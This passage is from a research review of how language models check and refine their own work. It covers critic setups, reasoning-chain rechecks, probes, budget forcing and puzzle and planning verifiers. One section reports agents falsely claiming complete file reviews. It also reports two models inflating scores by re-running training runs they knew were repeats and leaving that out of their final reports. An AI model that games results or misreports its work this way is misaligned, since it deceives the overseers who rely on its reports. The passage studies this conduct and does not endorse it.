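| Same session | The full conversation | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original instructions | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Second review in the same session | The full conversation and the first review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

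Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could have been due to chance. The first version of the paper had reported a significant advantage over every alternative. Song later re-examined the records and discovered that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. After Song excluded that run, the advantage over a single same-session review was no longer significant.

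A fresh session found slightly fewer errors than the original session, though it also raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that reading the work as its own was not the main reason the model missed errors. One likely reason the fresh session did not find more is that Song asked for a review in every condition. An explicit request may prompt the model to look for errors, much as "Wait" does in Tsui's test. Song also inserted the errors, so the experiment does not show how much a fresh session helps with mistakes from the model's own reasoning.

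The second review in the same session reported about as many problems as the first, but fewer of them were real. This may be because the model could see its first review and tried to add to it. The result favours running a second review in a new session. Some systems that write mathematical proofs also give each draft to a critic that has not seen how the draft was written.

### Critics from the same family and from others

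A fresh session changes what the model sees but not its weights, and therefore not its knowledge, while using a different model as the critic changes both. Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by models from the same family, meaning different sizes in one developer's series, and by models from other families. They used 37 models and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to social science questions.

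Critics from other model families brought the largest gains, while critics from the same family did only slightly better than self-checking. The pattern was clearest for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, both trained for reasoning. As models became better at solving the problems, they accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

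Some of this pattern would appear even if models did not favour their own work. When a strong model checks its own answers, the few errors left are hard for any critic to catch. When it checks models from other families, many of them are weaker and have more room to improve. A critic that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones raises a solver's accuracy from 50% to 89%, but from 90% only to 99%. The fall in false acceptances across families is better evidence that stronger models make better critics of others, because there the solvers stay roughly the same while the critic changes.

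Reasoning models may also gain little from a separate self-check because they have already done one. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can detect, a second check by the same model will mostly find nothing. This would also explain why the newest models in Lu and colleagues' study gained almost nothing from self-checking, while *Mind the Gap*, which tested older base models, found that its relative benefit grew with scale.

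A critic from another model family is therefore a sensible default for a user who can afford one, provided it is good enough at the task and makes different mistakes from the solver.

### Catching errors through disagreement

Another model can also expose an error without reading the solution, by solving the problem independently and getting a different answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents exposed errors in human experts' solutions this way. The researchers collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution, and gave only the problems to the agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools.

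The researchers initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected those solutions, all of these answers proved right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

The experts found the mistakes themselves, without Astra reviewing their work, but only after a conflicting answer gave them a reason to check again. People, too, can miss errors in their own work that they are able to recognise. A specific conflict also prompts a more focused check than a general request for review, because the reader knows that at least one of the two solutions is wrong, unless the question is ambiguous.

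The method works well here because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers, so two solvers who agree are probably both right. It can't reveal an error that both solvers make, and an expert whose answer matched Astra's had little reason to look again. When the answers conflict, the method also doesn't show which solver is wrong. Without web search, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly labeled impossible to solve.

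### The visible error may not be the original one

A critic that rightly rejects a solution may still blame the wrong step. Suppose a draft about $x^2 = 9$ contains these steps:

1. Taking square roots gives $x = 3$.
2. The equation therefore has exactly one solution.
3. A quadratic with exactly one solution has discriminant 0, so the discriminant is 0.

The discriminant, $b^2 - 4ac$, is 36, and a critic that calculates it will reject step 3. But step 3 follows from step 2, and the original mistake is in step 1. If the solver only changes the 0 to 36, the solution is still missing a root and is now also inconsistent.

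*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) examines the gap between where an error begins and where it becomes visible. A critic that reads from top to bottom usually checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps it has already accepted. Once it accepts a plausible but false step, it uses that step to judge the later ones, which can then look sound until one contradicts something the critic can check.

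PRO, a method from Wang and colleagues, also checks whether each step gives a valid basis for the next one. $I_i = 1$ means that step $i$ is supported by what comes before it, and $O_i = 1$ means that it supports what comes after. The usual critic raises its first alarm at the smallest $i$ with $I_i = 0$. PRO also raises an alarm where $I_i = 1$ but $O_i = 0$. Since the second check can only add alarms, PRO's first alarm never comes later than the usual critic's, and Wang and colleagues show that it sometimes comes earlier. They also show that the first check alone can't always find this earlier point, because two solutions can have the same $I_i$ at every step but differ in $O_i$.

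Either kind of alarm may still come after the original error. Where the answers to the two questions disagree, PRO breaks the steps involved into smaller ones and checks again. It then shortlists steps that might have caused the problem and compares them, using rewritten versions as evidence. In the example, rewriting step 1 to include $-3$ would remove the conflict, while rewriting step 3 alone would not. Wang and colleagues report that PRO located the first error more accurately than existing methods on several kinds of reasoning task.

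The gap exists only because critics accept invalid steps that look plausible. A critic that rejected every invalid step would stop at step 1. Which step the critic flags matters a great deal to methods like that of Samanta and colleagues, which keep everything before that step. If the critic flags step 3, the solver continues from the false claim that there is only one solution and may well make the same mistake again.

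### Errors a model never looked for, or noticed and left out

Models also miss some errors simply because they did not read the part of the work that contained them. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the record of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

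Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. In a refinement loop, a critic's claim to have checked every step is therefore weak evidence that it did. An automatic log of the files the critic opened would be more reliable, although it wouldn't show whether the critic read them carefully.

A model can also recognise a flaw in its work and not report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a better method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

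Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. Both noted in their working records that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also presented the methods as more original than they were.

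Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A lack of knowledge can't explain it, because each model had already identified the problem in its own notes, so adding "Wait" would not have given them any missing information. Hiding the history of a piece of work may make a critic more independent, but a critic in a fresh session that received only the final report would have been less able to find the problem, because the evidence was in the history.

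## Self-checking inside one long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they do much of their refinement inside that chain. For example, a model solving $x^2=9$ might write "$x=3$. Wait, what about negative numbers?", test $-3$, and give both roots, all in one response and without being asked to check its work.

In a loop with separate rounds, the critic's verdict determines whether another round takes place. In a single chain, the model can question a step, recheck it and move on without stating whether it was right, so researchers have to infer its judgement from what it writes next. The earlier attempt also stays in the model's context, which lets the model reuse the sound parts but also keeps the old mistake there while it writes every later line.

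Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes many solutions, a program compares their answers with the correct ones, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This rewards checking only indirectly, through the final answer. Training reinforces a recheck that catches an error and leads to a correct answer, but it reinforces a pointless recheck in a correct solution just as much.

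### Where "wait" comes from

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, "wait" and similar words became several times more common, which prompted reports that the model had learned to re-evaluate its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models. In 18 models that went straight to reinforcement learning from a base model that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH 500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one wrote "wait" more than once in 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning, also from bases without the word, 13 began using it.

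In models that already used the word "wait", reinforcement learning made it more or less frequent depending on the training recipe. One recipe raised its frequency in OLMo-3, a fully open model, from about 5 to 13 per 1,000 tokens. Another removed it from a small Qwen model that had learned to use it from examples, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The number of times a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how well it checks its work.

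The word "wait" does give some evidence of an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the opening of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Most uses of "wait" could still follow correct steps, because most steps are correct. If one step in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the uses of "wait" would follow an error, even at the rates measured after reinforcement learning.

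### How often a recheck changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens after a model first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another language model mark every line that stated a possible answer. They counted the passage between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or with another correct one, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

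Many of these confirmations are harmless because the answer was already correct. A better measure of error correction is how often a wrong answer is followed by a correct one. In two small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the next answer after a wrong one was correct only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

Across the eight models, the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That is a small gain for that many tokens, but it can matter for a strong model that makes few errors. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors. Some of that loss may come from the detector used to find the first answer.

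These counts leave out any mistake the model catches before giving its first answer. If it writes "wait" and fixes a faulty step halfway through, that correction counts as part of a successful first try. The same caution applies to their finding about training. In two models, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but raised the contribution of later reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Better checking before the first answer could account for part of the larger gains.

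*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reached a harsher conclusion, that later solutions in a chain do more harm than good. Excluding cases where the first and later solutions were both right, Qwen3-8B went from a right solution to a wrong one 15.5% of the time on AIME 2025, and from wrong to right 5.4% of the time. Yet when Kang and colleagues stopped the same model at its first answer on the same competition, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Both studies found that later solutions rarely correct a wrong first one. Their results may conflict because they divide the chain differently, since a model can try a bad alternative and still return to its first answer at the end. The final answer is what matters to a user, and it was right more often when the model continued.

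Jiang and colleagues also found signs that an old mistake becomes harder to correct as the chain grows. They inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that an early step was wrong. The model made a real correction 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but less than 5% of the time in later solutions, where it usually edited the wording and kept reasoning from the same mistake.

### Hesitation as a sign of difficulty

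When a model changes strategy partway through a chain of reasoning, its answer is often wrong. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million responses and found such shifts in 6.3% of them. On MATH 500, a small Qwen2.5 model was right in 14.4% of responses with a shift and 32.7% of those without. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 20.4% and 54.3%.

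A model is more likely to change strategy when a problem is going badly, so this doesn't show that shifting causes errors. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the small model's deficit from 18 points to about 8. Even in that comparison, the errors could have come first and prompted the shifts.

A model may also keep "thinking" after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probes could often predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b near the start of the chain, long before the text revealed them. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the choice emerged gradually as the models reasoned.

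Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large change in the predicted choice, but the evidence was inconsistent on whether the words and the change came at the same point. Backtracking is therefore better evidence that the model was uncertain about the question than that it changed its mind at that moment. *Oops, Wait* (2026) draws a related distinction. A "wait" before the probability of an answer jumps usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after the jump usually rechecks or restates a result.

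### Corrections that never appear in the reasoning

Some checking does not appear in the text. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5 to write one faulty calculation, such as $3+4=6$, for each problem in GSM8K and MATH 500. They inserted it into the reasoning of the model being tested and let that model continue. They then graded the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the answer that followed it.

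The three DeepSeek-R1 models corrected the mistakes in their GSM8K reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases, but often gave the right answer anyway. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning more often, in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH 500 cases. In a further 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively, it gave the right final answer without correcting its reasoning.

A model might get the right answer by remembering a published problem, or by ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested both explanations. Silent recoveries still occurred on newly written problems and when the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning. But they became rare when the error was the model's own, as corrections did in Tsui's tests. Silent recovery would also help little in a proof, where the written steps have to be correct.

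To find an internal signal behind the recoveries, the researchers compared pairs of runs on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Both runs in a pair ended with the right answer, but one had reached it despite faulty reasoning. At a given layer $\ell$ of the network, let $h$ be the model's internal state, averaged over the words of the final answer. The "critique vector" is the average difference between the two runs:

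$$v_\ell = \text{mean}\,(h_{\text{recovered}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

The words this vector made more likely included "Wait", "wrongly", "Nope" and "however". The vector could simply mark the presence of faulty text, but the model's internal states also differed between runs where it recovered and runs where it didn't, even though both contained planted errors.

Phan and colleagues then added a multiple of the vector to the models' internal state as they worked. On one benchmark, this raised by about 5 percentage points the share of faulty solutions in which the models found the error, though it sometimes made them reject correct solutions more often. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

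The effect was much smaller on ordinary problems. Adding the vector changed accuracy by −1.0 to +6.6 points across four models and four benchmarks, with an average of about +1.2. The largest gain was two problems out of 30. The vector may capture how models handle arithmetic slips, which is little help when an error comes from missing knowledge.

### Why a readable signal need not be a used one

Phan and colleagues built on earlier work that used a model's internal state to predict whether its answers were correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the intermediate answer in each stretch. They then trained a probe to predict the grade from the reasoning model's internal state at the end of the stretch.

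For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights, the probe ranked a correct answer to a MATH problem above a wrong one 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same probe did so only 63% of the time on logic puzzles, so it had not found a general signal of correctness. On math problems, stopping the model as soon as the probe rated an answer likely enough to be correct cut token use by 24% and barely changed accuracy, from 88.6% to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but do not make full use of this information.

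A model may not use a signal even if a probe can read it. The probe learned from thousands of graded answers which patterns go with success, but later parts of the network may not respond to those patterns. The signal may instead reflect how easy the problem is, in which case a probe could score well by predicting success on easy problems and failure on hard ones. Testing the probe on right and wrong answers to the same problem would prevent this.

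Interfering with the signal gives stronger evidence. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, could switch off the model's self-verification, so the model relied on the signal those heads carried. But checking a Countdown answer mostly means comparing a result with the target, which is far simpler than finding a gap in an argument.

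### Forcing a model to think longer

If rechecking helps, making a model do more of it should raise accuracy. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1* with "budget forcing". Whenever the model tries to end its reasoning, the system replaces the ending with "Wait" and lets the model continue. With a Qwen2.5 model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems out of 30.

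*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the same model improved when the researchers added "Wait" a fourth time but got worse when they added it a fifth. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking to strict limits on thinking length. A model does badly when it is cut off early, so accuracy rises as the limit rises, even if forcing the model past its natural stopping point adds nothing.

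Forcing does help when a model has stopped too soon or has an obvious error to find. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long inputs made two models reason more briefly about olympiad problems. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning improved both models' accuracy, especially when the researchers also removed the long input. Phan and colleagues found that repeating "Wait" also helped with planted errors, much as a single "Wait" did in Tsui's tests of the blind spot.

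A separate second pass can also help a weak model. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked small models to reconsider their first attempts, and one model's average accuracy on MATH 500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

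In *Budget Internalization*, the newest test, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. They then forced it to continue by adding "Wait" up to four times. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with letting the trained model stop by itself. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

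| Limit on the whole response | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens | −36.1 | −51.0 | −5.1 |
| About 64,000 tokens | 0.0 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

The large losses at the tight limit probably came from responses that were cut off before giving an answer. When the limit was generous, forcing added over 2,500 tokens per response and did not improve AIME scores.

The original model, by contrast, needed the larger token limit. Its AIME accuracy was 9.2% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000. Much of that rise came from finishing more responses, since 95% had hit the smaller limit. The trained model averaged about 5,000 tokens even when allowed 64,000, and at that limit it scored 30 points below the original. Its training had not rewarded unfinished responses. Forcing it to write more did not restore the original model's gains from longer responses,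 so adding text to a finished chain is evidently not the same as long reasoning that a model develops by itself.

### Error detection or more search?

A longer chain could help because the model detects its mistakes, or because it tries more routes until it finds a good one. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) shows why the difference matters. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each with two options, and only one sequence is right. A model that guesses at every step succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it could identify its first wrong step after each failure, it could keep the earlier steps, switch that one, and succeed within 21 attempts. If it could only tell that the last step was wrong, each failure would rule out only the sequence it had just tried.

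Their theorem also covers imperfect checking. If a solution has $n$ steps with at most $W$ options at each, and the model has a fixed chance of locating its first error, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to $nW$, whereas independent sampling can need exponentially many. If the model instead finds errors only in the second half of its solutions until it has eliminated them all, its chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve during the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts. The theorem assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has rejected. Real models do, and Wolf and colleagues found that the resulting loops caused many chains to fail.

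They also measured progress inside real chains. They cut a small DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning on AIME 2025 about every 1,000 tokens, let the model finish from each point many times, and recorded how often it succeeded. In successful chains, this rate generally rose. Most self-corrections barely changed it, some lowered it, and a few raised it sharply. In those few cases the model could have detected a real error, but switching to a better approach by luck would produce the same jump.

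A direct test would compare a recheck with a fresh attempt of the same length. If the model detects errors, rechecking should do better than the fresh attempt after a wrong draft and should leave correct drafts unchanged. If it is only searching, the fresh attempt should do about as well. Researchers could also compare a chain's final answer with the most common answer among all those the chain considered. If the final answers are no more accurate than the most common ones, the model may be sampling within its own response. Researchers could also switch off an internal checking signal such as the one in the Countdown model. If longer chains help because the model detects errors, this should remove the benefit of continuing without making first answers less accurate.

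## Structured search problems: puzzles, graph colouring and planning

Structured search problems, such as graph colouring, number puzzles and planning (finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal), have explicit rules, many candidate solutions and a short mechanical check. A program can check both a solution and a criticism of it, so researchers can see exactly where a refinement loop goes wrong. These problems should suit self-checking unusually well, because the critic needs no outside knowledge and only has to apply each rule correctly.

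### A check with 17 steps

Stechly and colleagues print a full record of GPT-4 trying to colour a network of 14 points and 17 links with three colours. The table shows its second attempt, with R for red, B for blue and G for green. Each row lists only a point's links to higher-numbered points, so every link appears once.

| Point | Linked to |
|---|---|
| 0 (R) | 7 (B), 8 (G), 9 (G), 11 (B) |
| 1 (R) | 13 (G) |
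| 2 (B) | 9 (G) |
| 3 (B) | 8 (G), **11 (B)**, 12 (G) |
| 4 (B) | 12 (G) |
| 5 (R) | 11 (B) |
| 6 (R) | 9 (G) |
| 7 (B) | 10 (R), 13 (G) |
| 9 (G) | 11 (B) |
| 10 (R) | 13 (G) |
| 11 (B) | 13 (G) |

Sixteen links join different colours, and one joins two blue points, 3 and 11. Changing point 3 to red would solve the problem. But when GPT-4 criticised this attempt, it reported clashes between 2 and 3, between 7 and 11, and between 9 and 13. The points in each pair have the same colour, but no link joins them. GPT-4 missed the real clash, and its next attempt changed ten of the 14 points and had two clashes. Its verdict on the second attempt was still correct, so a test that scored only verdicts would count this check as successful.

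Small error rates add up, as they do in long step-by-step solutions. If a critic wrongly reports a clash on 1% of the links that have none, and its errors are independent, it will reject 16% of correct colourings of this network and 76% of correct colourings of a network with 144 links.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems each from the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 1, 1, 4 and 6 can be combined as 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks using a hand that can hold one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and conditions disguised, so that a model can't rely on text about blocks in its training data.

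GPT-4 wrote a solution, judged it in a separate request, and tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted a solution or after 15 rounds. The researchers separately measured GPT-4's error rates as a critic, using a mixture of its own solutions and others they had constructed. All figures are percentages.

| Domain | Accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy with self-criticism | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
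|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 95.8 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 97.1 | 0.5 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct solutions and 6.5% of wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance, but GPT-4's acceptance was clearly almost worthless as evidence that a solution was correct. With these rates, the RESTART formula gives 11% accuracy among accepted solutions, below the 16% of a single attempt. The loop did even worse because it rejected most correct colourings and replaced them with later, usually worse attempts. Given 100 correct colourings, GPT-4 described a clash between unlinked points in 72 and misreported a point's colour in 29.

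Blocksworld was the only domain where self-criticism helped. GPT-4 accepted 53 of its 55 correct plans, but it also accepted 17 of its 45 wrong ones (38%, twice the rate in the mixed set). Forty of the wrong plans contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. GPT-4 rejected 25 of these, but it never correctly identified the first impossible action and the condition it broke.

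Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict raised the loop's accuracy in the Game of 24 from 3% to 32%. GPT-4 then rejected only 4.3% of correct solutions and accepted 0.2% of wrong ones, but the check needed 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, the same change lowered the false rejection rate to 60.2%, yet the loop solved none of the 100 problems. Blocksworld accuracy fell from 55% to 53%. A general instruction to think step by step may be enough for checking a Game of 24 answer, which takes three arithmetic operations, but it doesn't ensure that a model goes through a graph's 17 links one at a time.

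### Replacing the critic with a program

The same researchers then used programs as critics. A mathematics library evaluated the Game of 24 answers, a simple loop checked the links of each network, and VAL, an established plan validator, simulated each plan. All three are sound, meaning they accept only correct solutions, and they also accept every correct solution, so the refinement process could never discard a correct first attempt.

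The programs gave three levels of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. The refinement loops ran for up to 15 rounds. In a further test, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Domain | Verdict only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
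|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In three domains, richer feedback added little or nothing. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from making many guesses and reliably recognising a correct one. Without the verifier, choosing the most common of 15 answers solved only 14% of the colouring problems. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt does not grow with every failure. In the Game of 24, 150 fresh attempts solved 70% of the problems. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate search over partial solutions, costs about the same and solved 74% in earlier work.

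Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well. Naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, a difference far too large to be chance. This may be because a plan's actions happen in order, so if the first error the program reports is in the fifth action, the first four can be carried out. In graph colouring, a clash doesn't show which of the two points to change, and changing either may cause a new clash.

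In the proposed LLM-Modulo arrangement, language models suggest solutions and sound verifiers decide which ones to accept. The guarantee covers only the rules in the verifiers, so an accepted plan can still break a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### Testing the restart model

These results allow a direct test of RESTART. The verifier makes no errors, and every fresh attempt starts from the same prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. Using the accuracy of one attempt as $p$ gives these predictions, in percentages.

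| Domain | One attempt | 15 attempts, predicted | 15 attempts, actual | 25 attempts, predicted | 25 attempts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 54 | 28 | 72 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 93 | 40 | 99 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | >99.9 | 68 | >99.9 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 46 | 9 | 64 | 14 |

The predictions are far too high because they treat every problem as equally hard. If problem $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the share of $M$ problems solved within $N$ attempts is

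$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

When problems differ in difficulty, the expected share solved after repeated attempts is never higher than the average success rate would predict, and it is much lower when the model has almost no chance on some of them. Suppose that GPT-4 solves 30 of the colouring problems half the time, 16 of them 7% of the time, and the other 54 never. Its average success rate is then 16%, but it would solve only 41% of the problems within 15 attempts and 43% within 25, close to the actual results. Differences in difficulty can therefore explain the gap, but other mixtures would fit too, so the example does not establish how hard each problem was.

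In the Game of 24, the measured $p$ may also have been too high by chance, since the starting accuracy of 5% came from only five solved problems. If the true rate were 2.2% for every problem, the formula would predict 28% after 15 attempts and 43% after 25, almost exactly what happened. But it would also predict 96% after 150 attempts, and GPT-4 solved only 70%, so here too some problems must have been much harder than others.

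The formula still works for a single problem, but a user can't estimate from average accuracy how much a larger budget would help. Ten extra attempts solved only four more colouring problems. Fifteen rounds of accurate feedback solved at most 38% of the colouring problems, so there is no sign that refinement solved any that fresh attempts could not. In Blocksworld, however, feedback that named the first error led to solutions for at least 15 problems that 25 fresh attempts did not solve.

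### Checking a plan one action at a time

In December 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results from self-criticism in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from 2024 and no outside checker. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%.

Each problem was in PDDL, a formal language that lists every action's preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. For each action in the plan, the critic had to:

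1. Copy out the action's preconditions.
2. Check them against the current state of the blocks.
3. Apply the action and write down the new state.

The critic had to check every action before giving a verdict. If it rejected the plan, the model wrote a new one with access to the earlier plans and criticisms. This process ran for up to ten rounds.

Bohnet and colleagues print an example with five blocks. At the start, block 5 is on 2, 2 is on 1, 1 is on 4, and 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. The ninth action in the first plan is to pick up block 2, which is under two others. The critic approves the first eight actions and correctly rejects the ninth because block 2 isn't clear, but it also gives a false reason, that block 2 isn't on the table. The second plan fails in a similar way. The third plan reaches the goal in six actions but continues with an unnecessary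 attempt to pick up block 1, which is still on block 4. The critic catches that too. Because the state is written down, the model can look up where each block is instead of working it out again from the start.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentages. In the last column, feedback from VAL replaces the model's criticism. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through locked rooms.

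| Problems | One plan | Self-criticism | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

The 89.3% in Blocksworld required a majority vote over five criticisms of each plan. Without voting, the figure was 85.5%. The critic rarely rejected correct plans, and its main remaining error was accepting wrong ones.

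The researchers removed the instructions one after another to find out which ones mattered, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Accuracy before any criticism stayed between 55% and 57%.

| Critic | Final accuracy | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, worked examples, five votes | 84.6 | 14.0 |
| Full instructions, worked examples, one vote | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| Worked examples also removed | 79.5 | 6.1 |
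| Rules of the domain also removed | 74.4 | 5.8 |
| Three-step procedure also removed | 64.0 | 4.1 |
| Instruction to check each action also removed | 57.5 | 3.4 |

With the last prompt, the gain almost disappeared, even though the prompt still asked the model to reason through its verdict. The low number of calls suggests that the critic accepted too many wrong plans. Every problem needs at least two calls, one for the plan and one for the criticism, so an average of 3.4 means that the critic usually accepted a plan very early. Many of those plans must have been wrong, since final accuracy was only 57.5%. The worked examples made almost no difference, which also answers the possible objection that the method relies on an outside checker because the researchers had used a validator to confirm the verdicts in those examples.

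### Why the two studies differ

Self-criticism improved accuracy in Blocksworld in both studies, but by different amounts. The improvement from VAL's feedback can serve as a benchmark, since VAL is a nearly ideal critic. In the earlier study, VAL's feedback raised GPT-4's accuracy from 40% to 87%, while GPT-4's own criticism raised it to 55%, about a third of that improvement. In the later study, Gemini's own criticism gave 86% of the improvement from VAL's feedback, and 95% with voting.

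Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the earlier study's critic prompts, and most of the gain disappeared. These are the accuracies in percentages.

| Problem description and prompt | Before criticism | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| English, with step-by-step reasoning | 20.3 | 29.7 |
| PDDL | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| PDDL, with step-by-step reasoning | 39.2 | 65.0 |

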